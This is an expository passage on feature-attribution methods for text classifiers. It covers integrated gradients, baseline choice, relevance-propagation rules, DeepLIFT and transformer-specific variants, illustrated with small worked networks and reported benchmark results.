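With five steps, the gradient in the example is zero at the first two points and (3, −3) at the other three. The average is (1.8, −1.8), so the scores are 3.6, −1.8 and 0. Their total is 20% too high. With 25 steps, the total is 4% too high. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, which was more non-linear.

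A larger error in the total does not necessarily mean a worse ranking. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) compared 50 steps with 250 for a BERT sentiment classifier. The average error in the total fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but comprehensiveness barely changed, from 0.345 to 0.352. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the predicted class's probability after the top-scoring words (here the top 20%) are removed. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, using a model that rates how much a text expresses agency, or goal-directedness. Their faithfulness curves were almost identical from 50 steps upward, and they chose 300 only because the total kept improving up to about that point.

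Any path from the baseline to the document would satisfy completeness, so choosing the straight line needs a separate justification. Sundararajan and colleagues appealed to symmetry, the requirement that two inputs get the same score if they are interchangeable in the network and have the same value as each other in both the document and the baseline. They presented integrated gradients as the only path method that guarantees this. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and gives stronger sets of requirements that only integrated gradients satisfies. Those requirements cover how credit is divided, but not whether a network behaves sensibly on the inputs along the line, which is the harder problem for text.

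### What counts as an empty text?

Completeness makes the scores add up to the document's logit minus the baseline's, so a poor baseline distorts every score. If the baseline replaces each word with a filler whose vector is (0.5, 0), the three fillers give the biased network a logit of 3 for space, compared with 1.5 for the real document. The scores become 4.5 for "orbit", −4.5 for "doctor" and −1.5 for "the". They still add up to 1.5 − 3 = −1.5, but "the" now looks like evidence against space only because the filler raises the logit for space.

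Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline that conveys no signal and gives an output near zero. They use a black picture for images and all-zero vectors for text. No word has an all-zero vector, but they chose it because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, and the zero vector is the shortest. If the tracing starts from probabilities, the output can't be near zero for every class at once, because the probabilities sum to one. The small network gives each of its three classes a probability of one third for an all-zero document, so the word scores explain how far a class's probability moves from one third.

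Two special tokens are alternatives to the zero vector. The padding token fills short texts up to a fixed length. The mask token comes from the pre-training of encoders such as BERT, which are trained to predict the words it hides. Enguehard prefers the mask token because training has made it a stand-in for any word, while the padding vector is untrained and could lie close to some word by accident. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer the mask token, but they suspect that padding fails because training does change its vector. They measured the model's output on texts that repeated a single token. With 25 tokens, the output was 0.05 for mask and 0.80 for padding. With one token, it was about 1.4 for both, so neither is neutral in very short texts.

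The choice of baseline can matter a lot. In Enguehard's experiments with a DistilBERT classifier (a smaller version of BERT) on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, switching the baseline from padding to mask raised the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients from 0.251 to 0.445. Gradient × input, which has no baseline, stayed at 0.112, so a change in the test itself can't explain the gain.

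But the advantage of mask doesn't hold for every model. Aghababaei and colleagues compared four baselines on their agency model, which builds on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Mask was consistently the worst, by a small but statistically significant margin. Zero vectors, padding and the average of all word vectors did about equally well, and the team chose zero because it usually kept the baseline's output lowest. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) made a similar comparison on a model that judges whether a document answers a search query, and chose padding because zero vectors left too much of the relevance signal in place, 0.67 compared with 1 for the original texts.

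Language models that predict text from left to right usually have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that such models never learn to treat zero vectors or padding as an absence of information. The paper's own model is trained with masking, so it can use the mask token as a baseline. For any other classifier, the evidence favours testing the candidate baselines. One forward pass shows which logits a supposedly empty text produces, and those logits belong in the report along with the scores.

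### Between the words

Even with a good baseline, the straight line passes through points that correspond to no word. The point halfway between "orbit" and a zero vector is (1, 0), which the small network handles like any other input. A large network has only received the vectors in its vocabulary. Its training doesn't determine how it behaves between them, but the average still includes its slopes there.

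*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) proposed a path that stays closer to real words. The method starts from the input word and searches its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary for an anchor, a word that lies roughly between the input word and the baseline. It adjusts any of the anchor's vector values that fall outside the range between the word and the baseline, so that each value only increases or only decreases along the path. It then repeats the search from the anchor. On DistilBERT and SST-2, this reduced the average distance from the path to the nearest word vector from 0.344 to 0.227.

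With a padding baseline, discretized integrated gradients beat the ordinary version and three other methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. People who ranked highlighted sentences also preferred it, which is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness. Closeness to words correlated only weakly with better scores, at 0.32 on average, with a range from −0.68 to 1.00. On the IMDb film reviews, anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary gave nearly all of the improvement. The log-odds score (lower is better) was −0.446 for the ordinary straight-line version, −0.834 for random anchors and −0.878 for the best version of the discretized method.

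Enguehard's tables cast doubt on the explanation. The discretized path has higher comprehensiveness than the straight line in all nine combinations when the baseline is padding, but lower in all nine when it is mask. Passing through real words may therefore have mainly compensated for a bad baseline.

Adding points to the discretized path makes it longer instead of denser, so the error in the total grows. Sanyal and Ren insert midpoints between existing points to reduce this error, but Sinha Roy and Kundu still measured median errors of 30% to 110% with that method. Their own version spaces points evenly along the straight line and then moves each to a nearby word, which reduced the errors to between 15% and 31%. It scored better than both older methods on almost every measure. However, it also used the mask token as its baseline, while the figures for ordinary integrated gradients on SST-2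 match those that Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new path from that of the new baseline. Enguehard tested ordinary integrated gradients with the mask token on DistilBERT and SST-2 and got a higher comprehensiveness than the new method did (0.445 against 0.389), though the two test set-ups may differ in detail.

A more recent alternative path also gives little reason to abandon the straight line for text. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) introduces the strongest patterns in the input first and the details later. This suits images, but on text its strict form did worse than the straight line in three of four settings. In the same experiments, integrated gradients with the straight line had a better faithfulness score than gradient × input in three settings and a worse one with BERT-large on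 IMDb.

Moving each word to a real neighbour doesn't guarantee a real sentence either. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) raises this objection for genetic data, where every value on a discretized path can be valid even though the combination never occurs in any person. With text, all the words change at once, and the sentence halfway along the path may mean something different or nothing.

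Enguehard addresses this with sequential integrated gradients, which moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real vector and keeps the others fixed. Completeness then holds for each word separately, so before a rescaling that is the same for the whole text, a word's score equals the output for the full text minus the output with that word masked. The scores no longer add up to the change from a fully masked text. With zero vectors in place of the mask token, the small network with the bias gives scores of 1.5, −3 and 0, the same as the last row of the table. These sum to −1.5, although the logit is 1.5.

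With mask as the baseline, the sequential method scored higher on comprehensiveness than ordinary integrated gradients in seven of Enguehard's nine combinations. It was also much less sensitive to the choice between mask and padding, as expected, since only one word is missing at a time. Aghababaei and colleagues found no such advantage on their agency model, except in comprehensiveness on texts of up to ten tokens. On short posts, the sequential method took 4.66 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 for ordinary integrated gradients, and the time grows with text length because every word needs its own path. Enguehard needed about five days to score 2,000 IMDb reviews with BERT.

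Most of that work is unnecessary if you only need to rank words. Each word's score equals a difference between two outputs, so masking the word and running the classifier once more gives the same ranking, apart from numerical error, without computing gradients.

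## How does relevance propagation carry the score through the hidden layers?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scores all the words in a document with one forward pass and one backward pass. Integrated gradients needs dozens of backward passes per document, and masking words one at a time needs an extra run of the classifier for each word. Bach and colleagues proposed LRP in 2015 for image classifiers, and Arras and colleagues were the first to apply it to text.

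LRP divides the target class's logit among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's share among the units in the layer below, and continues down to the word vectors. A unit's share is called its relevance.

### The basic rule

Take a unit j whose value before the ReLU is z_j = Σ_i a_i · w_ij + b_j. Here a_i is the value of unit i in the layer below, w_ij is the weight that connects them, and b_j is the bias. Leaving biases aside for the moment, the procedure is:

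1. Run the classifier on the document and keep the value of every unit.
2. Set the relevance of the target class's logit to the logit itself, and the relevance of every other class's logit to zero.
3. Divide each unit's relevance R_j among the units below in proportion to their contributions, so that unit i receives (a_i · w_ij / z_j) · R_j from unit j.
4. Add up what each unit receives from all the units above it.
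5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 down to the word vectors, then add up the relevance over each word's dimensions.

The ReLU needs no separate rule, because relevance passes through it unchanged. An inactive unit has a value of zero, so it contributes nothing to the layer above and receives no relevance.

The fractions in step 3 add up to one for each unit, so no relevance disappears on the way down:

Σ R over the word vectors = Σ R over any hidden layer = logit of the target class

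Relevance propagation divides a hidden unit's relevance among its inputs according to the fraction of the unit's value that each one contributed. Without a bias, these fractions add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This property is called conservation. Individual fractions can still be negative or larger than one. In the small network without a bias, "orbit doctor the" has a logit of 3 for space, all of which goes to h1. The value of h1 is 1, made up of 2 from "orbit", −1 from "doctor" and 0 from "the". Dividing these contributions by 1 and multiplying by 3 gives the words scores of 6, −3 and 0, which add up to the logit.

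Like completeness, conservation fixes only the total, so the case for LRP depends on how it sets the fractions.

### What happens to the bias

With the bias of −0.5, h1 again receives the whole logit, which is now 1.5. Its value of 0.5 is the sum of 2 from "orbit", −1 from "doctor", 0 from "the" and −0.5 from the bias. Multiplying each contribution by 1.5 / 0.5 = 3 gives 6, −3, 0 and −1.5. If the −1.5 stays assigned to the bias, the word scores add up to 3 instead of the logit's 1.5.

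The other option, as in the linear case, is to divide the bias's share among the inputs. Arras and colleagues did this in their first experiments by adding b_j / n to each of a unit's n contributions. In the small network, h1 depends on six numbers, two for each word, so each word gets a third of the −1.5. The scores become 5.5, −3.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1.5.

"The" now counts as evidence against space, although deleting it leaves the logit at 1.5. Its entire score comes from the bias. The scores also depend on how the layers are defined. If the sum of the word vectors, s, counts as a separate layer, the bias is first split between s1 and s2, and the same classifier gives scores of 5.4, −3.5 and −0.4. When the signs of weak words matter, it is therefore safer to report the bias's share separately than to divide it among the words.

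### Layer by layer through a text classifier

The convolutional network that Arras and colleagues trained on 20 Newsgroups has only a few layers, so the relevance is easy to follow from a logit back through the 800 filters to the pairs of neighbouring words.

The top layer is linear. Each filter's relevance is its highest value in the document times its weight for the target class, plus 1/800 of the class's bias, apart from a small correction described below. A filter with a negative weight for the class usually gets negative relevance, which it passes on to the words that activated it.

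The next layer down is max-pooling, which kept only each filter's highest value. A document of 400 words has 399 pairs of neighbouring words, and the pair with the highest value receives all of the filter's relevance. The result is sparse because each filter passes relevance to only two words, and a word outside every winning pair scores exactly zero. How sparse it is depends on how often filters share the same winning pair, since 800 filters could in principle cover all 400 words.

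An informative word can get a score of zero because of max-pooling. Suppose a filter has a value of 0.9 at one mention of a shuttle and 0.8 at another, far away in the same document. The first mention gets all of the relevance and the second gets none. But deleting the first mention would lower the filter's output only to 0.8, because max-pooling would then select the second. A ranking of words by relevance therefore overstates how much the prediction depends on the first mention and hides the second completely.

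The relevance then passes back through the convolution. Suppose the winning pair is "space shuttle", the filter's relevance is 2, and its value of 0.8 is made up of 0.3 from "space", 0.7 from "shuttle" and −0.2 from the bias. Splitting the bias equally between the words gives contributions of 0.2 and 0.6, so "space" gets a relevance of 0.5 and "shuttle" 1.5. In the real network, the relevance is divided among 600 numbers, 300 for each word. Each word's total relevance is the sum of its 300 values over all the filters that passed relevance to it.

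### When LRP equals gradient × input

For the small network with the bias, LRP and gradient × input both gave 6, −3 and 0. Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016 that this match follows from how the two methods work.

Write g_j for the slope of the target logit with respect to unit j. At the top of the network, the logit's relevance is its own value, and its slope with respect to itself is 1, so relevance equals value times slope. Suppose the same holds for every unit in some layer, so that R_j = a_j · g_j. The basic rule then gives a unit in the layer below

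R_i = Σ_j (a_i · w_ij / z_j) · a_j · g_j

An active ReLU has a_j = z_j, so the two cancel, and an inactive one contributes nothing. The relevance of unit i is then a_i times the sum of w_ij · g_j over the active units, and by the chain rule that sum is the slope for unit i. Relevance therefore equals value times slope in this layer too, and the same holds for each earlier layer down to the word vectors. It also holds for max-pooling, where both the relevance and the gradient pass only to the largest input.

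LRP and gradient × input give equal scores only if LRP uses the basic rule, with biases keeping their shares, and the network is made of weighted sums, ReLUs and maximums. Splitting the bias makes the scores differ, as the values 5.5, −3.5 and −0.5 show. When the scores are equal, agreement between the two methods is not independent confirmation of a ranking.

Other activation functions also break the equality. Ancona and colleagues proved that the basic rule amounts to replacing the slope of each activation function f with the ratio f(z) / z. For tanh, this ratio is the average slope between 0 and z, a reasonable substitute. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at z = 0, so its ratio is not an average slope and becomes very large near 0. At z = 0.01, the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. In their experiments, LRP failed to produce meaningful scores with sigmoid units, and they suspect that such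 large ratios concentrate the scores on a few inputs.

### The ε and γ rules

The basic rule divides by z_j, which can be close to zero. The ε rule adds a small number of the same sign to the denominator:

R_i = Σ_j a_i · w_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

With ε = 0.1 at h1, the denominator in the small network rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the scores shrink to 5, −2.5 and 0. The shrinkage is much stronger for a unit that is barely active. If the bias were −0.99, h1 would be 0.01. The basic rule would still give scores of 6, −3 and 0, but ε = 0.1 would shrink them to an eleventh of those values. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses an ε of 0.1 partly because it damps relevance through units with small sums and makes the result smoother.

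Damping everything that passes through weak units can also remove real signal. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls the value of ε "kind of arbitrary" and prefers to compute the basic rule as gradient × input, which needs no ε because it involves no division. Arras and colleagues set ε to 0.01 and divided it equally among the inputs, as they did with the bias. Dividing ε this way preserves conservation, but as ε grows, the scores approach an equal split among the inputs, regardless of their contributions.

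The γ rule favours positive evidence by replacing each weight w with w + γ · max(w, 0). *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents it as a remedy for the noise that appears when ε dominates the denominator. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) points out that as γ grows without limit, the γ rule becomes the z+ rule, which ignores negative contributions.

| Rule, applied to the network with the bias | orbit | doctor | the | Absorbed by bias and ε |
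|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule, bias keeps its share | 6 | −3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Basic rule, bias split equally | 5.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| ε = 0.1 at h1 | 5 | −2.5 | 0 | −1 |
| γ = 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| z+ (positive contributions only) | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 1.5. The z+ rule's scores are smaller and never negative here, which makes the display cleaner, but they misrepresent the effect of two of the three words. The rule gives "doctor" a score of zero, although deleting that word would raise the logit by 3, and gives "the" a positive score, although deleting it would change nothing.

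Another drawback of the γ rule for text is that its simple form assumes a layer's inputs are never negative, as *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) explains. Word vectors contain many negative numbers, and multiplying a negative input by a positive weight gives a negative contribution, so the simple rule would amplify some of the negative contributions it is meant to play down. A longer version of the rule treats positive and negative inputs separately.

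A related rule, αβ, weights positive contributions by α and negative ones by β, usually with α − β = 1. Conservation then requires each unit to have contributions of both signs. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, point out that the literature leaves this assumption implicit. The small network violates it at the first step because the space logit has only a positive contribution, from h1. With α = 2 and β = 1, h1 would receive 3 instead of 1.5. Gibaru and Nyiri repair the rule by normalising whichever kind of contribution is present.

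### DeepLIFT: propagating differences

DeepLIFT also works backward layer by layer, but it distributes the difference between the document's logit and the baseline's. At each activation function, it replaces the slope with the change in output divided by the change in input between the baseline and the document.

In the small network with the bias and an all-zero baseline, the sum inside h1 rises from −0.5 to 0.5, while the value of h1 rises from 0 to 0.5. The second change is half the first, so DeepLIFT halves the gradient × input scores to 3, −1.5 and 0. Integrated gradients gave the same scores but required many steps along the path.

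The bias is the same for the baseline and the document, so it cancels out and receives no share. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). When x is 10.1, the output is 0.1. Gradient × input assigns 10.1 to x and −10 to the bias, whereas DeepLIFT assigns 0.1 to x. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from earlier, DeepLIFT gives x the full increase of 1 at x = 2, whereas the basic LRP rule and gradient × input both give it nothing.

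*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that each DeepLIFT step is equivalent to integrated gradients within a single layer. Over several layers the two methods can differ, because average slopes do not obey the chain rule. But Ancona and colleagues found a very high correlation between them on most tasks, which makes DeepLIFT a fast approximation of integrated gradients. The correlation was lower for a recurrent network that classified film reviews, because that network multiplies signals together.

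### Multiplied signals in recurrent networks

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network that carries a memory from word to word. It controls the memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal. A gate of 0 blocks the signal and a gate of 1 lets all of it through. The network computes each gate from the text, so the words influence both the gate and the signal it multiplies.

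The rules for weighted sums do not cover products. If a signal of 4 is multiplied by a gate of 0.5 and the result is the logit, the logit is 2. Gradient × input gives the signal a score of 0.5 · 4 = 2 and the gate a score of 4 · 0.5 = 2, so the scores add up to 4, twice the logit. DeepLIFT can make the same mistake if it uses the product's ordinary gradient. Ancona and colleagues show this with the function ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2). At (2, 1) the output is 1, but with an all-zero baseline DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 1, for a total of 2.

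In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed giving all of the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. In the example, the signal gets 2 and the gate gets 0. They argue that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, since a nearly closed gate makes the product small, and a small product receives little relevance from above. Gradient × input gives the same result if one treats the gate as a constant during the backward pass.

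A drawback of this choice is that a word such as "hardly" gets no score if it affects the prediction only by half closing a gate. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) lists three alternatives, which divide the relevance between the two factors equally, in proportion to their values, or in proportion to their absolute values. It defends the original rule by arguing that gates control the flow of information and are not information themselves. That argument is weaker for architectures in which both factors carry content. *MambaLRP* (2024), which adapts LRP to a newer kind of sequence model, gives half the relevance to each factor in that model's gates. Transformers also multiply signals in their attention layers and need further rules.

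Arras and colleagues tested their rule on an LSTM that Li and colleagues had trained to sort sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The network reads each sentence in both directions and classifies 46.3% of the test sentences correctly, or 82.9% when the only classes are positive and negative. To test the rule, Arras and colleagues deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences of at least ten words by setting the deleted words' vectors to zero.

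For sentences the network had classified correctly, they deleted the words with the highest scores for the true class first. Accuracy fell faster with LRP than with gradient saliency or random deletion. For misclassified sentences, they deleted the lowest-scoring words first to see whether this would correct the prediction. LRP again did best, while gradient saliency did worse than random deletion. Words with the lowest LRP scores count against the true class, but those with the lowest saliency scores hardly matter. Arras and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with their convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups.

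The experiment also compared the two treatments of the bias. Assigning the biases their own shares worked slightly better than redistributing those shares, which fits the objection that redistribution credits words with scores they did not contribute.

In individual sentences, a word's score depended on its context. When the target class was "very negative", "n't" got a negative score in "do n't waste your money", where it softens a negative word, but a positive score before "worth" or "good". So some of the effect of negation must reach the logit through signals as well as gates.

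These results support LRP as a whole over gradient saliency, but they provide little evidence about the gate rule because the experiment did not include gradient × input, which also produces signed scores, or any other way of dividing a product's relevance between its factors.

### Who chooses the rules?

In the small network, the score of "doctor" ranges from −3.5 to 0 depending on the rule, so the choice of rule needs a justification. People often combine several rules in one network. *EVO-LRP* (2025) describes the usual assignments of rules to layers as heuristics and replaces them with an automated search for the settings that do best on measures of explanation quality. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) criticizes the need to change the settings with the dataset. Tuning can help, but a quality measure used to tune the rules is no longer independent evidence that the scores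 are right.

The traditional justification is deep Taylor decomposition, which approximates each unit by a linear function around a nearby point where its relevance is zero. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* shows how each rule follows from a different choice of that point. The theory therefore doesn't determine which rule to use, because it leaves the choice of point open.

Two recent papers look for a common foundation. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) calls the existing methods a "zoo of recipes" and derives both gradients and the αβ rules from games in which two players trace paths back through the network. Gibaru and Nyiri derive the basic, z+ and αβ rules from a single optimisation problem. Each rule is the one way of dividing the logit that satisfies conservation and exactly matches a given set of reference proportions. This gives LRP the mathematical basis that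 critics said it lacked. But someone still has to choose the reference, and Gibaru and Nyiri say that their theorem neither singles one out nor guarantees faithful scores.

### Do the upper layers matter?

A more serious criticism is that some rules nearly ignore the part of the network that distinguishes the classes. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traced the problem to rules that pass on only positive shares.

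Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other one. If all the relevance starts on the left, the left unit holds 60% of it after one layer, 52% after two and 50.4% after three. If it all starts on the right, the left unit holds 40%, then 48%, then 49.6%. The target class determines only where the relevance starts, so after a few layers it has little effect on how the relevance is distributed.

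Negative shares prevent this. Suppose each unit passes 3 times its relevance to the unit directly below and −2 times to the other, so the shares still add up to one. Starting with a relevance of 1 on the left gives the left unit 3, 13 and 63 after one, two and three layers, while starting on the right gives it −2, −12 and −62. The two cases stay far apart, but the scores grow quickly and largely cancel each other out, which helps explain why signed rules produce noisier results.

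Sixt and colleagues proved that long chains of positive shares converge in this way under mild conditions. They then tested image classifiers by starting the backward pass from random relevance values in the upper layers. For all the modified methods except the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, the results pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means identical up to scale). When they traced the logit of a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one, the converging methods produced almost identical heat maps.

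Using the basic rule for the top layers and a converging rule below them helped only partly. The top layers could then change the brightness of whole regions of an image, but not which details stood out within a region. Subtracting the scores for other classes did not fix the underlying problem either.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped develop LRP, defended it against a related test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The test replaces the upper layers' weights with random ones and checks that the heat map changes. The researchers argue that the usual measure of similarity favors noisy heat maps, since one made of random values would change completely and score very well. They also point out that the randomized upper layers still receive the same values from the trained lower layers. If those lower layers do not respond to the surface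 of a lake, no upper layer can make the lake relevant, so a faithful heat map should stay partly the same.

They also compared the methods by blurring the highest-scoring parts of 1,000 images. Several LRP variants did substantially better than gradient × input and integrated gradients, despite doing worse on the randomisation test. They conclude that the randomisation test can be used to check whether an explanation depends on the weights at all, but not to rank methods.

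These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heat maps change. They do not address the result for randomly chosen classes, where the network is fully trained and only the class being explained changes. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests that such heat maps show what input information the network used, rather than scoring the inputs. If so, they may still be informative, but they cannot show which words favour medicine over space.

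The newest measurements suggest a trade-off between sensitivity to the class and stability under noise. On VGG-16, a standard image network, Gibaru and Nyiri found that every rule they tested except the basic one ranked the pixels almost the same way for a second class as for the first. But adding a tiny amount of noise to the image changed the basic rule's scores by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the others.

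The criticism mostly doesn't apply to a shallow text classifier that uses the basic rule, like the convolutional network of Arras and colleagues. It applies more to recurrent networks, because relevance passes through the memory once for every word, so a 30-word sentence acts like a stack of 30 layers. Sixt and colleagues expect positive-only rules to converge there too, and note that the LSTM experiment used the basic rule. For any other combination of rules and network, running a second backward pass from a different class is a check that takes little compute. If the words rank in nearly the same order for space and for medicine, the ranking is weak evidence about either class.

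## What changes when the classifier is a transformer?

The propagation rules described so far cover weighted sums, ReLUs and maximums. BERT and most other encoders are transformers, which also multiply together quantities computed from the text and rescale every vector by its own spread. Both operations break conservation, so LRP needs extra rules for them, and researchers disagree about what those rules should be.

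A transformer classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In BERT, each token starts as a word vector plus a second vector that encodes its position in the text. The first token is a special classification token. Each layer updates every token's vector. After the last layer (the twelfth in BERT-base), the classifier computes its logits from the classification token's vector.

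### Attention, residual connections and normalisation

Tokens exchange information through attention. A layer computes three new vectors from each token's vector, called its query, key and value. To update token j, it multiplies j's query with the key of every token i, which gives one match score per token. A softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

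A_ji = softmax over i of (q_j · k_i / √d)

o_j = Σ_i A_ji · v_i

Here d is the length of the key vectors. This attention softmax is separate from the output softmax, which turns logits into class probabilities. Starting from a logit avoids the output softmax, but the relevance still has to pass back through the attention softmaxes. BERT-base has 144 of them, because each of its 12 layers has 12 parallel attention heads.

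A residual connection then adds the token's old vector to the attention output. This is an ordinary sum, so the basic LRP rule can divide relevance between the two parts. The next step is a feed-forward block, which has two linear layers with an activation function between them, followed by another residual connection. Layer normalisation keeps the vectors at a stable scale. It subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers from each number, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift.

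After one layer, the vector at the position of "orbit" already contains some information from "doctor", and every further layer mixes them more. A score for that position in a middle layer is therefore not a score for the word "orbit", and getting word scores requires propagating relevance all the way back to the input. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, stopped propagating relevance at the layer they were studying because they only wanted to know which attention heads mattered. Later papers use this "partial LRP" as a baseline for word scores, but a poor result there is little evidence against LRP that continues down to the words.

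### Where the simple rules fail

A single attention head is enough to show the problem. Suppose the classification token's query is 1, and each word's vector consists of a key and a value, which are (2.1, 4) for "orbit" and (1, 0) for "doctor". We leave out the classification token's own key and value, and the scaling by √d. The match scores are 2.1 and 1, so the attention weights are almost exactly 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 0.75 · 4 + 0.25 · 0 = 3, which we take as the logit for space.

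"Doctor" has a value of zero, but it takes up a quarter of the attention. Without it, the weight of "orbit" would rise to 1 and the logit to 4.

Gradient × input gives too much credit here. The logit depends on the values, the keys and the query, and their gradient × input scores add up to 4.65 instead of 3. As with the gates of an LSTM, each factor in a product gets credit for the whole product.

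Normalisation causes the opposite error. It turns the vector (4, 2), which has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, into (1, −1), and it turns (8, 4) into (1, −1) as well. Since scaling the vector never changes the result, the products of slope and value add up to zero over the vector's dimensions. If a token's vector affects the logit only through a normalisation step, gradient × input gives that token a total score of zero, however important the token is.

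In *XAI for Transformers* (2022), Ali, Schnake and colleagues analysed these failures and proposed fixing them by treating parts of the forward pass as constants during the backward pass. Others call this method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues proposed AttnLRP, which also sends relevance through the attention weights.

### Two sets of rules

| Step, going backward | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
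|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the values | All relevance goes to the values | Half goes to the values, half to the attention weights |
| Attention softmax | Receives nothing | Gradient × input within this step |
| Product of query and key | Receives nothing | Half goes to the query, half to the key |
| Normalisation | Standard deviation is a constant | Standard deviation is a constant |
| Linear layers and residual sums | Basic or ε rule | Basic or ε rule |

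If the standard deviation is held fixed, normalisation becomes a weighted sum of its inputs. For the vector (4, 2), the first output is half of 4 minus half of 2, so the inputs contribute 2 and −1 to the output of 1.

CP-LRP treats attention weights the way Arras and colleagues treated LSTM gates and has the same drawback. If a word affects the prediction only by changing the attention that other words receive, CP-LRP gives it no score.

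AttnLRP's rule for the attention softmax is

R(z_i) = z_i · (R(A_i) − A_i · Σ_k R(A_k))

where z_i is a match score, A_i the attention weight it produces, and R the relevance. In the example, the logit of 3 first splits into 1.5 for the values and 1.5 for the weights. Both halves go entirely to "orbit", because the value of "doctor" is zero. The softmax rule then gives 2.1 · (1.5 − 0.75 · 1.5) = 0.79 to the match score of "orbit" and 1 · (0 − 0.25 · 1.5) = −0.375 to that of "doctor". Each word's key gets half of its match score's relevance, and the query gets the other half.

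| Method | orbit | doctor | Classification token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 4.58 | −0.75 | 0.82 | 4.65 |
| CP-LRP | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 1.89 | −0.19 | 0.21 | 1.91 |
| Logit with the word minus logit without it | 3 | −1 | – | 2 |

CP-LRP's scores add up to the logit, and its score for "orbit" is exactly right, but it misses the effect of "doctor". AttnLRP gives "doctor" a small negative score, but its scores add up to less than two thirds of the logit. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* acknowledges that the softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance. It defends the loss by comparing it to the share of relevance a bias term takes, since a softmax produces non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero.

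Another weakness of the softmax rule is that its scores can change when the same amount is added to every match score, even though the softmax cancels that amount out. If both keys in the example were lower by 1, the attention weights, the logit and the effect of deleting either word would stay the same. But the match score of "doctor" would be 0, so AttnLRP would give the word a score of 0 instead of −0.19. A logit's gradient has a similar weakness, because it changes when the same amount is added to every logit.

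Both methods can run as ordinary gradient × input on a slightly modified network. For CP-LRP, the programmer marks the attention weights and standard deviations as constants. For AttnLRP, the programmer replaces every product with half the product plus a constant equal to the other half, which leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradients. *A Close Look* proves that this approach gives the same scores as the explicit rules. On BERT-base, the approach took a little more than half the time of the AttnLRP toolbox that computes relevance layer by layer.

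The name LRP covers other variants too. According to the same paper, early transformer versions left out propagation through the feed-forward blocks, and the first complete implementation appeared in 2023. Two papers that report results for "LRP on BERT" may therefore have tested different methods.

### Finding the subject of a verb

*A Close Look* compared the methods on a task in which grammar determines the most relevant word. A language model chooses between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and the methods attribute the difference between the two logits to the input tokens. Each of the roughly 29,000 Wikipedia sentences has at least one misleading noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. The test measures how often one of a method's two highest-scoring tokens belongs to the subject, counting only sentences where the model chose the right verb form.

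| Model | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | Gradient saliency | Gradient × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.775 | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.705 | 0.738 | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP was clearly the best on Llama but came behind CP-LRP on GPT-2. A third method, ALTI-Logit, did best on GPT-2, scoring 0.867. It also treats attention weights as constants, but it credits the feed-forward blocks directly instead of tracing their share back to the tokens. The same methods did best on the larger versions of GPT-2 and Llama. The paper has no explanation for the differences between the model families, which have similar components.

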